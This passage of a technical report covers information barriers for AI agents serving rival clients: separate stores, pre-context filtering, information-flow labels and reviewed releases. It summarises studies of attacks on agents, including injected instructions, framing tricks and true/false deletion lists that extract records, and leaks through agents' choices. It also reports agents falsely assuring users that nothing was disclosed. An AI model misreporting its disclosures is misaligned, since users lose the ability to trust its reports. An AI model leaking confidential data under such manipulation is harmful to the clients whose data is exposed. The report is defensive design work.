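| Intapp Walls | Lists of people for each wall | The person's, if the firm uses walls that follow time or document activity. Otherwise, the list is fixed |
| Harvey with Intapp | Lists copied from Intapp | The person's, but only as far as Intapp's lists reflect it |
| iManage Security Policy Manager | Policies for a matter, client or team | Nobody's. The list is fixed until staff change it, and most agents inherit a person's permissions |
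| Microsoft barriers with Copilot | Segments based on directory entries | Nobody's. The segment reflects the person's current job |

Neither these companies' descriptions nor the guide to Microsoft's product includes a rule that allows or denies an agent's request based on what the agent has already read. Some of the products do record the information such a rule would need. Harvey records every access attempt, and Intapp tracks activity by AI tools and sends alerts about suspicious patterns. The companies present these records as evidence for compliance staff and courts.

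Permissions based on a person's history would not make up for this, because they do not prevent the leak that the write rule blocks. If Jane may work for both Bank A and Oil Company P, her agent could copy Oil Company P's figures into a Bank A memo. A colleague who works for Bank A and Oil Company Q could then read those figures without anyone having gone outside the access lists.

Pereyra's limit of one matter per agent would prevent this in the same way as Sandhu's fixed session labels, provided each session starts empty. The firm would still use its conflict system to decide which matters Jane may open, and it would need her history to make sure she could never open a session for Bank B.

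## Separating what an agent remembers and retrieves

Information from one client's work can reach another client's session through saved notes, search indexes, caches, helper agents and trained weights, even after the conversation is cleared. The firm has to decide which clients may share a store of documents and notes, and then control each of these routes.

### Three ways to divide the stores

The firm could give each client its own agent and a separate store holding the client's documents, the agent's notes and a search index of both. It could instead use the groups from graph colouring and give one agent and one store to each group of clients that do not conflict. Or it could run one agent for everyone, start every session empty and let each session open only the stores that its label permits.

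Given the fuel dispute between Oil Company P and Airline R, suitable groups are Bank A with P, Bank B with Oil Company Q and Airline R, and Bank C alone. Four pairs of clients then share a store (A-P, B-Q, B-R and Q-R), and none of them conflict. If a single agent serves all six clients but keeps a separate store for each, no pairs share a store. But developers may find it easier to put everything in one store and filter each search by client. All 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2) then share a store, and five of them conflict.

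| Design | Pairs sharing a store | Conflicting pairs | Clients that could receive Bank A's data if the search filter failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent and store per client | 0 | 0 | None |
| One agent and store per conflict-free group | 4 | 0 | Oil Company P |
| One agent, six separate stores | 0 | 0 | None |
| One agent, one filtered pool | 15 | 5 | All five others |

Separate stores need not cost much. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate model for each department of an organisation, and puts the cost of servers for a large model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per copy. The firm can avoid most of that expense, because one model that keeps nothing between requests can work with all six stores in turn. The firm would still have to maintain six indexes and six sets of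 permissions.

The larger drawback is that the agent cannot apply what it learns from one client to another. If it finds a better way to value a lender's bad loans while working for Bank A, it cannot use that method for Bank B. Groups recover little of this learning, because a bank's lessons are most useful to other banks, which the groups keep apart. A shared playbook of methods would recover more, but it could reveal one client's work to another, as in the research group that Bhattarai and Vu describe. A person could review each method, remove the client's details and add the result to the sanitised information that every session may read. The reviewer would also have to consider what the method implies, since a new checklist for buying regional lenders suggests that some client wants to buy one.

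Separate stores can still fail, but each failure affects fewer clients. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues, attackers who guessed or obtained passwords got into a department's database in 2 of 35 attempts. With one database per client, each such break-in would expose one client, whereas a stolen password for a single shared database would expose all six.

Six separate stores are therefore the best default, and it matters less whether one agent or six use them. One agent is easier to update, but a fault in the program that opens the stores would affect every client. Groups are the weakest choice for a firm whose clients may start to compete, because the firm would then have to discard any agent that had read both clients' files.

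### Filtering before the model reads anything

An agent that serves everyone needs a program that decides what each session may read. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, sets out a rule for a personal agent that talks both to its owner and to outsiders. Each item in the agent's memory carries its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use item *m* in conversation *C* only if

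> V(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*m*)

where V(*C*) is the set of people who can see the conversation and Aud(*m*) is the item's audience. In words, everyone who is present now must have been present then.

Suppose Jane's agent recorded Bank A's highest price on a call between Jane and Bank A's finance director. It then recorded the terms of a loan on a later call that Oil Company P's treasurer also joined. When all three talk again, the agent may use the loan terms but not the price, because the treasurer was not on the first call. When Jane talks to the finance director alone, the agent may use both.

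Under this rule, adding people to a conversation can only reduce what the agent may use. If the program cannot determine who is present, it treats the conversation as open to anyone and admits only public items. Text that an attacker plants in one conversation keeps that conversation's audience restriction, so it cannot reach anyone outside that audience.

An advisory firm would also need the program to check that every client named on an item appears in the session's label. Jane belongs to every audience, so without this check, a session with Jane alone may use everything that any of her clients has told her. If she used that session to write Bank A's valuation, Oil Company P's budget might be in the context.

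Liu argues that if the firm instead lets the model read everything and filters its answers, the filter comes too late, because the model has already read the secret. Deleting Bank A's name from an answer would not undo the effect of Bank A's plan on a ranking prepared for Bank B.

In Liu's test of 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context, and the program fell back to public items in all 16 cases that required it. Liu acknowledges that the first result follows from the design of the rule, so the test is evidence that the software applied the rule correctly, but it doesn't measure how well the software would resist real attackers.

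### Asking the model to keep secrets

The alternative is to give the model everything, tell it who is asking and what the rules are, and rely on it to withhold what that person may not see. *GATEMEM* (2026) measured how well this works when people in one institution share an assistant. The benchmark has 91 invented histories, each involving about 13 people, set in medicine, offices, education and households. The assistant is tested on 2,218 questions. Some come from people entitled to an answer, some from people who are not, and some ask about information the assistant should have forgotten.

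The results for one model, GPT-5.4, show how much depends on what the assistant reads before it answers:

| What the model reads | Office: correct answers to entitled people | Office: violations | Medicine: correct answers to entitled people | Medicine: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 91.4% | 10.4% |
| Search results, without access rules | 74.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% | 25.0% |
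| Search results, with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 37.1% | 10.9% |

A violation is an answer that reveals protected information or fails to refuse or redact when it should. With the whole history in its context, the model gave the best answers but produced violations in a third of the office tests. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so in 19.3%. Newer models may do better, but even a 1% rate would be too high for a firm that handles thousands of requests.

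Models can also reveal a secret while appearing to withhold it. In one example, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. One assistant marked its answer as redacted but still linked the patient to the infection chart.

Adding access rules to the search reduced violations but did not eliminate them, probably in part because the benchmark's permissions are detailed and change as the history goes on. For example, a relative may learn the time of an appointment but not the test results. Separating clients is simpler because the filter depends only on which clients' information an item contains. An exact filter is therefore more practical for the advisory firm, although *GATEMEM* tested neither an exact filter nor rival clients.

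Filtering also makes answers worse. In the medical tests, access rules cut correct answers from 64.8% to 37.1%. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which simulated users talking to agents over many sessions, found that stricter filters lowered both leakage and the quality of answers. Some of this loss is intended, because a filter should withhold Bank A's plan from Bank B even if the plan would improve the advice to Bank B. The avoidable loss occurs when filters withhold a client's own information from its own session, and accurate labels would reduce it.

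The firm can use both methods if the filter comes first. Once the filter has removed every other client's data, the model can judge finer questions, such as which of Bank A's employees should hear about a planned redundancy. A mistake by the model would then disclose information only within Bank A.

### The context and its summaries

If an agent reads files from two clients in one session, information from both ends up in its context. Limiting each session to one client prevents this, and ending the session clears the context completely. But agents often summarise long conversations to make room for more text, and any summary the agent saves will outlast the session.

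Like any saved note, a summary takes the label of the session that wrote it, so a later session for Bank A alone is not allowed to load a summary from a joint session for Bank A and Oil Company P. Liu had a similar problem with summaries that combined facts from several audiences without recording each fact's source. The program could not check them fact by fact, so it withheld them from everyone except the owner. The firm could avoid some of these refusals by writing a separate summary for each client, as long as each summary comes from a session that read only that client's files.

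Deleting a document does not delete what a summary says about it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe LinEra, a system that records every source the model could see when it wrote a memory. Deleting a source then makes all the memories based on it unreadable. This is thorough but can be expensive:

| How the model wrote its memories | Memories lost after deleting 1% of the conversation | Score on later questions, before and after |
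|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 to 13.8 |
| From four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 to 30.7 |

Short summaries with few sources are therefore easier to delete cleanly, which helps a firm that may have to remove one client's information at the end of an engagement.

### Persistent memory

Persistent memory can mix clients' information even when every original note has the right label, because later processing can drop the label. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a fault in a memory system. A user called Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at three o'clock. A later step extracted that fact and saved it without an owner, and the system let everyone read facts that had no owner. The developers found the fault before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original note to the new fact.

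The firm should require every program that creates a note to copy the labels of the note's sources onto it. It should also reverse the default so that nobody can read an unlabeled note. A missing label would then cause an inconvenient refusal instead of a leak.

Sanitised notes need checking together as well as one by one. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examines secrets that no single record contains but that an agent can work out by joining records from separate sessions. One sanitised note might mention a bank that is about to replace its chief executive, and another might say that the same bank wants to buy a regional lender. Together they could identify Bank A. The paper also found that memory systems disclosed less partly because their searches missed relevant records. A low leak rate can therefore be the result of poor search, in which case a better search would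 reveal more.

Deleting a fact from an agent's memory may not be enough to remove it, because related entries can still reveal it. *MemLeak* (2026), a benchmark for agents that store images as well as text, tested this by deleting facts along with the text and images filed under them. Even so, 12.0% of the deleted facts could be recovered from images filed under other facts. For example, pictures of a dive watch and a coral reef could reveal a deleted hobby. Without any images, the recovery rate was zero. A deletion method that searched for entries with related meanings reduced the rate from 12.0% to 2.0%.

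An agent's answer that it has no record of something is also weak evidence of deletion. *GATEMEM* tests only whether deleted information reappears in answers, and states that it does not certify erasure from databases, indexes or caches. Lin and colleagues describe another benchmark, MemCut, which separately measures what an ordinary search recovers and what a model can recover when given the surviving records directly. The firm would need the direct test, because a later change to the search could make it return records that it now misses. If the firm cannot confirm that every copy and summary is gone, it should delete the whole store or keep the old label on whatever remains.

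### The search index

When several clients share a search index, their only protection is a filter, which has to work on every route into the data.

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that their own group built. They created four teams of six agents within one customer's account. One agent in each team saved two secrets, one for the team and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. The rules allowed 28 of these 192 searches and forbade the other 164. The service returned the secret in 72 of the forbidden searches (43.9%) and missed it in 4 of the allowed ones.

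These searches used a key for the whole account and named the agent's team in the request. A separate test of the same service found no leaks in 80 searches by agents outside the writer's team, so the leak rate evidently depends on the test setup. Neither result measures leaks between MemClaw's customers. That gap matters less here because the advisory firm would be a single customer, and its six clients would be in the position of the teams. Even strong isolation between the firm's account and other customers' accounts would not keep Bank A's data out of Bank B's session.

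The service also let agents fetch a record directly by its number. It identified the agent but checked only that the record belonged to the agent's customer, so an agent could fetch another team's record. The developers fixed this during the study. When Margalit and colleagues tested it again, the service refused all 36 forbidden requests with the same "not found" reply it would give for a record that did not exist.

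*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found a similar fault in another product, a memory system called AgentMemory, which did not keep users apart. A later report traced the fault to a missing filter in the system's shared search function. The paper also found that a query to a different system, Mem0, about one service's dependencies returned 18 records, 17 of them irrelevant. In a shared index, some of the irrelevant records could belong to other clients.

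A separate index for each client removes the need to filter records by client. If the firm has to use a shared index, the search should select the client's records before ranking them, and a second program should check the owner of every result. Lin and colleagues report that, in experiments by Mudgal and colleagues with invented users, dividing the store, filtering by owner and checking the returned results could each block leaks between users. Using more than one of these measures protects against a fault in any one of them.

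Removing a document from the index stops future searches from finding it, but doesn't affect an agent that has already retrieved it. The firm has to keep the agent's history until it has also erased whatever the agent saved from the search results.

### Records that look alike

A filter works only if the agent is looking at the right client's record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 87 customer-service tasks from a retail benchmark. They gave each customer a namesake in the same postcode area and ran 13 agents through every task. The benchmark's original lookup returns only the first customer whose name and postcode match. When the namesake came first, the agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed that customer's data in more than nine out of ten. Two of the newest models also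 changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

Zhao and colleagues then compared different lookups. The figures below are for a user who knows the right street address. In the first three rows with a namesake, each figure is an average over tests where the namesake came first and tests where the right customer came first.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
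|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake | Not possible | Not possible | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match, with part of each address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns nothing until the user's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Hiding part of the address led to a leak that the table does not show. Agents read out the remaining street names to find out which customer was asking, and this revealed the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where it could happen. The last lookup avoided this because the agent never received the other record. Its zeros follow from its design and hold only if the user is truthful, since anyone who knows the street could pass the check.

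The advisory firm could have the same trouble with two subsidiaries that have nearly the same name, or two matters called "Project North". It should lock each session to one client number at the start and have every lookup use that number automatically, so that the agent never searches for clients by name and cannot pick the wrong one. Whoever opens the session can still pick the wrong client, so the firm should show the client's full name and number and ask for confirmation.

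### Faults in a hosted service

Separate stores within the firm's account do not protect the firm from a fault at its supplier. Asana, which sells software for managing teams' work, began letting customers connect their data to AI tools on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug in the connection, which it took offline until 17 June. Its notice to customers, quoted by UpGuard (2025), said the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the connection. UpGuard adds that no outside attack caused the incident.

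According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the exposure was limited to what each user had permission to access, but it could have included project details, discussions and uploaded files. In The Register, a technology news site, Lyons noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error.

Customers who relied on Asana's status page learned of the problem late. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the status posts, lists "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentions a bug on 16 June. An advisory firm would need to know sooner, because it might have to warn its own clients. It can ask suppliers to promise prompt notice and supply logs of which accounts received its data. It can also keep documents such as Bank A's plan off any service that holds other companies' data, which is the only one of these measures that would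 prevent the leak.

### Shared caches

Suppliers save money by reusing a model's cached results across requests. A cache can therefore carry one client's information into another's session, even if the two clients have separate memories and indexes.

Inspecting the text would not always reveal this. Lin and colleagues describe a study called R²ECAP, in which a model sometimes made different decisions depending on whether it reused cached results or processed the same text again. The cached results still carried information from the context in which the model first produced them. A shared cache can also leak information through timing, since an unusually fast reply about a document suggests that someone else recently asked about it.

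The firm should give each client its own cache and delete it at the end of the session. Sessions may safely share cached results for public text, such as general instructions, if the model processed that text before it read anything from a client. This is harder to check with a hosted model, so the firm would have to rely on its supplier's settings and promises.

Deleting a document does not clear the cached results that came from it, and a command to clear them can fail. Zhang and colleagues built an application that was meant to erase its data after each session. Files stayed on the user's computer in 3 of 30 runs, after the software crashed. Data stayed on the server in 4 of another 30 runs, because of network failures, a program crash and a locked file. These tests are small, but they show why the firm should wait for confirmation that the deletion worked before it clears an agent's history.

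### Helper agents

When agents divide their work among helpers, clients' information mixes if one helper keeps its own memory and works for several agents. It can also mix through conversation between agents. *Topology Matters* (2025) measures leaks of this kind. One agent holds private data and is told to be cautious about sharing it, while another is told to gather every type of information the task requires. A barrier should hold regardless of which agent is more persistent.

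Each helper should take the label of the session that started it, start empty, and end with that session. It should be able to talk only to agents whose labels permit them to receive its information. The files that helpers use need labels too, because switching off a helper's memory would not be enough. In experiments that Lin and colleagues describe, some agents without a memory tool passed goals to later agents through shared files.

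Deleting the main agent's notes does not delete any copies its helpers made. To reset the history, the firm has to end every helper and erase its files. This is practical only if the system kept a list of the helpers each session started.

### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen documents, for example to teach it how the firm writes valuations. If the documents come from Bank A and Bank B, they all change the same weights, so every later session with that model may reflect both banks' documents.

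Nobody can split those weights into Bank A's part and Bank B's part. In a simple form of training, each step replaces the weights *w* with

> *w* − η *g*(*w*, *x*)

where *x* is a document, *g* measures how the model's error on that document changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the weights start at *w*₀ and the firm trains first on Bank A's document *a* and then on Bank B's document *b*:

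1. After Bank A's document, the weights are *w*₁ = *w*₀ − η *g*(*w*₀, *a*).
2. After Bank B's document, they are *w*₂ = *w*₁ − η *g*(*w*₁, *b*).
3. Undoing the first step by adding back η *g*(*w*₀, *a*) gives *w*₀ − η *g*(*w*₁, *b*).
4. Training on Bank B's document alone would have given *w*₀ − η *g*(*w*₀, *b*).

The last two results generally differ, because the firm calculated Bank B's step at *w*₁, which Bank A's document had already changed. Real training takes thousands of steps or more, and each step depends on all the earlier ones.

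The weights therefore need a label that covers both banks. In Sandhu's scheme that label is SYSHIGH, which no session may have, so nobody could use the model. Labelling the model "Bank A" would let Bank A's sessions draw on Bank B's documents. The model may have kept very little of either bank's documents, but the firm has no reliable way to prove that.

The simplest control is to keep client documents out of training and let the agent look them up when it needs them. If training is worth the trouble, the firm can leave the main model unchanged and train a separate adapter for each client. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model when it runs. Zhang and colleagues mention one system that manages thousands of adapters for a single model, and another that switches them on according to the user's permissions. The second can also merge adapters, but the firm should not merge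 those for Bank A and Bank B, because the merged weights would again need a label covering both.

Deleting the training documents does not change the weights. If the firm trained an adapter on Bank A's documents, it can easily remove the adapter, and deleting every copy clears Bank A's information from the weights. If the firm trained the main model instead, it has to return to a version saved before it used those documents and repeat any later training without them. It also has to check where the later training data came from, because examples written by the old model could carry Bank A's information into the new one.

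## Controlling what an agent writes, sends and does

Separate stores limit what each session can read, but any session's output could still go to the wrong client, and some sessions have to read two clients' files. Information flow control handles both problems by tracking labels from an agent's inputs to its outputs and blocking any output whose label does not permit its destination. The Brewer-Nash write rule is a coarse version of this that stops all writing once a subject has read two clients' files.

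Ordinary permissions do not check whether the recipient should receive what an agent sends. Wei and Xiong note that permission to use a mail tool does not specify which mail the agent may send. A restriction can also be lost when a task passes from one system to another. For example, an agent told to send one summary to Alice may act with a general credential for sending mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid. Wei and Xiong would define an agent's authority by its effects, including which data it may disclose and to whom.

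### Following the labels through one task

Suppose Jane asks an agent to read Bank A's acquisition plan and Oil Company P's budget, and then send each client a short memo about its borrowing. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that can label each piece of data with the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces, only people in both sets may read the result.

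Jane and Bank A may read the plan, and Jane and Oil Company P may read the budget. After the agent has read both files, the label on everything it writes is

> {Jane, Bank A} ∩ {Jane, Oil Company P} = {Jane}

Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks that every recipient is in the label.

| Step | Who may receive the agent's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jane sets the task | anyone | |
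| Agent reads Bank A's plan | Jane, Bank A | granted |
| Agent reads Oil Company P's budget | Jane | granted |
| Agent sends Bank A its memo | Jane | blocked |
| Agent sends Oil Company P its memo | Jane | blocked |
| Agent shows Jane both drafts | Jane | granted |

Both memos may be harmless, but the program blocks them because, like the write rule, it treats anything the agent writes as possibly containing anything the agent has read. If the agent had sent Bank A's memo before opening the budget, the program would have allowed that memo but still blocked the second.

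The check has to cover every channel through which the agent can disclose data. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, which is reasonable when the user owns all the data. A firm whose clients talk to the agent directly must check replies as well. Messages between agents also need checking. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. They warn that an agent can file a correct final document after disclosing confidential data in earlier messages.

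An agent without access to a file can also ask another agent that has access. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called SEAgent that records flows between agents and tools as a graph and applies fixed rules to each path. It stopped all the attacks in their tests, including those that went through a second agent, and agents running with it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected system.

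### Why labels spread until little can be sent

If an agent's label can only become stricter as it reads, the agent soon has nobody it may write to. This problem, called label creep, can happen even when every pair of files has a reader in common. Suppose Jane and Tom may read one file, Tom and Dick a second, and Jane and Dick a third. An agent that has read any two of these files can still report to one person, but once it reads the third, it can't report to anyone.

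In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such restrictions accumulate when an agent combines tools. They wrote 16 security policies for a catalogue of 32 tools and tested every combination of two and three policies. Their strict mode allows a tool only if it has clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. The looser mode lets tools without that clearance handle the data but still prevents it from leaving the organisation.

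| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Triples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Looser | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These figures count all possible combinations, many of which no agent would need, so they overstate the loss in daily work. But the loss increases from pairs to triples, so it may be greater still for agents that chain a dozen tools.

Changing how agents are connected limits the spread of sensitivity labels to some extent. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. They measured the share of calls that brought in sensitive data or ran after the agent had already received some. Labels spread less when agents could talk directly, because a sensitive message that passes through an intermediary also labels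 the intermediary. Of the four standard layouts, the one with a central coordinator did worst. With four sensitive calls per task, its share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher than in a layout with exactly the links each task needed.

Using more agents also slowed the spread, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But direct links take a lot of work to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Labels still accumulated in even the best layout, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax them.

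### Planning without seeing the data

The agent in Jane's task did not need to read either file to decide what to do, because her request already determined the steps. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this by dividing the work between two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted data but cannot influence the program's steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the quarantined model has no tools, and that a custom interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

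FIDES uses a similar division. When a tool returns data that would tighten the planner's label, the system stores the data under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. Jane's task would then run like this:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads Bank A's plan and receives the name `plan`, with the contents hidden.
2. It calls the tool that reads Oil Company P's budget and receives the name `budget`.
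3. It asks a quarantined model to write a memo from `plan`. The memo's label is {Jane, Bank A}.
4. It asks a fresh quarantined model to write a memo from `budget`. That memo's label is {Jane, Oil Company P}.
5. It sends each memo to its client, and both pass the check.

The planner's label never changes, because the planner has read neither file. Step 4 needs a fresh model, because if the same quarantined model wrote about the budget with the plan still in its context, the second memo would need both labels.

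This works less well when the next step depends on what a file contains. If Jane asks the agent to book a meeting only if Bank A's plan mentions a deadline, something has to read the plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that in CaMeL, the agent's plan cannot depend on results that arrive while the task is running. FIDES lets the planner open a variable and accept the stricter label, or ask the quarantined model a question with only a few possible answers. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text because it carries at most one bit of information.

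For client secrets, the firm would have to count those bits. Suppose Bank A's highest price is a whole number of millions between 1 and 1,024. The planner can find it with ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the range. A policy that allowed any number of one-bit answers would therefore let the planner learn the exact price.

### Security and task-completion results

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The basic agent in the table shows the model everything it retrieves. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack, and the attack counts exclude cases the benchmark misjudged.

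| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks in both designs, and hiding the data let the agent do much of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Hiding the data also made the agent worse at travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

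Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion at up to 30% for defences of this kind. They argue that the comparison is unfair because the protected agent works alone, while the unprotected one would need a human to approve its risky actions. They therefore counted how many tasks each design could finish without any approvals. Their design, PRUDENTIA, adds a planner that knows the labels and policies and can take them into account.

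| Agent, using o3-mini | Tasks completed without any human approval |
|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic, with approval only when a check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals over the whole test and FIDES needed 36.8, while they completed similar shares of tasks overall (73.2% and 75.7%). Fewer requests also make people more likely to read each one, since those who see too many start approving them without reading. Newer models have overtaken all the ones tested, so these controls probably reduce task completion by less now.

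However, the security figures measure whether an outsider can hijack the agent, not whether rival clients' data stays apart. In the policies that Kolluri and colleagues describe, a tool may send data if either the recipients are entitled to it or the decision to send came from a trusted context. The second condition makes sense when the user owns the data and may share it with anyone. But at the advisory firm, Jane's instructions and the clients' files could all count as trusted, so the agent could send Bank A's price to Oil Company P because Jane's request led it to. The firm should let the agent send data only to recipients who are entitled to it, even when the decision to send came from a trusted context.

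### Finer labels and reviewed releases

Labelling individual values instead of whole files delays label creep. If Oil Company P's budget contains a column of published oil prices, an agent that reads only that column can still write to anyone. But once a single model call reads values from two clients, its output carries both clients' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes its context as one stream of text fragments, and the boundaries between fragments do not determine which parts should share a label.

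Some researchers therefore estimate which inputs an output actually used and keep only those inputs' labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of label creep this way on one small model, but missed flows in 3.9% of episodes. *GIF* (2026) estimates the flow between individual fragments of text and passes the result to a separate component that allows or denies the action. A miss rate near 4% may be acceptable in an extra defence against attackers, but it is too high for an information barrier, because each missed flow could take a client's secret to a competitor without that client's label.

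A reviewed release keeps the cautious labels but lets something outside the agent approve a particular output. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested one such design, FlowSeal, against people who try to talk an agent into revealing someone's records. They first attacked a defence made up only of instructions to obtain consent whenever the agent receives a request for information. In one attack, they asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent treated this as ordinary teamwork rather than a request for information, so it never sought consent. Their three attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items.

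FlowSeal intercepts every call that writes or shares data, without relying on the agent's judgement. If the destination is not already authorised, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and returns only "safe" or "blocked". A summary of two records needs authorisation for both. In tests, leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The proof of confidentiality holds unless the checking model makes a mistake. The tests did not include hidden instructions of the kind AgentDojo uses, so the two sets of results complement each other.

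This type of checker suits text unrelated to the secrets an agent has read, such as a request to move a meeting. It cannot approve a joint memo for Bank A and Oil Company P, because the memo is supposed to draw on their files. Releasing that memo requires the clients' consent and a separate approver. Kolluri and colleagues took a similar view. They don't let their agent ask for a file's confidentiality label to be lifted, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Instead, they ask a person to approve each call.

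The approver should also look up the original consent rather than rely on an agent's report of it. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, no agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. If an agent wrongly reports that "Oil Company P has agreed", the other agents could therefore fail to catch the mistake before the release.

| Remedy | What happens to Jane's two memos | Main limitation |
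|---|---|---|
| A separate session for each client | Both go out | Neither session can combine the clients' data |
| A planner that never sees the data | Both go out | The plan cannot easily adapt to what the files contain |
| Labels on individual values | Each goes out if its model call read only that client's values | Labels merge whenever one call reads both clients' values |
| A reviewed release | Each goes out after approval | Delay, and mistakes by the reviewer |

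For two independent memos, separate sessions are the simplest choice and need no new technology. The hidden-data planner is worth its complexity when one request covers many clients and the steps are the same for each. The firm should use reviewed releases only for work that has to combine clients' information, because reviewers are more likely to read cases properly if they see only a few unusual ones a week.

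### Choices reveal information as well as words

FIDES guarantees only that protected data does not flow directly into an output. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools an agent calls may still learn something from its decisions. Preventing this completely would require blocking almost every outside action after the agent has read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

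In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents reveal this way. An agent learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. The second site offered one option for each possible fact and a general option that worked equally well. In one scenario, the agent read that the user belonged to a trade union and then registered the user for a community event, either through the union or as an individual. Every session began with an instruction not to tell any website about the user's personal details or other accounts.

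The test used six models and 9,760 sessions. In the 7,630 sessions where the agent had learned a secret, it chose the option that matched the secret 61.1% of the time and the general option 31.2% of the time. In the remaining control sessions, where it had learned nothing, it chose the general option 87.2% of the time. Preference for a particular option does not explain the difference, because agents holding a different secret from the same list chose a given option in only 1.2% of sessions.

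Knowing the rule did not help much. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it did so anyway in 56.7% of them. In 34.5% of all sessions with a leak, its final reply assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. One model opened the help page for the user's own subscription plan and explained that it had used the plan's name only internally, to pick the right page.

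The websites were simple and artificial, and the agents kept their full history, so the rate on real sites could differ. The advisory firm faces the same risk. An agent that has read Bank A's plan might open a data supplier's page on the regional lender when a report on the whole sector would do. The supplier's log would then link the firm to that lender. The firm can reduce this risk by deciding which outside pages a task needs before the agent reads any secrets, or by fetching the same standard set of reports for every bank.

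An agent can also reveal facts by what it leaves unchanged. In another of the attacks by Shim and colleagues, someone gives the agent a list of true and false statements about a person and asks it to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements that remain are the true ones. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent with an earlier defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal. Bank B could try this by sending a list of possible takeover targets and asking the agent to remove those that are "no longer available".

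#### Recommendations built on competitors' data

A recommended price can convey a competitor's information without using any of the competitor's words. RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it non-public lease data and that its software used this data to recommend rents, reducing competition between them. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data when its software sets rents, use such data to train its models only if it is at least 12 months old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

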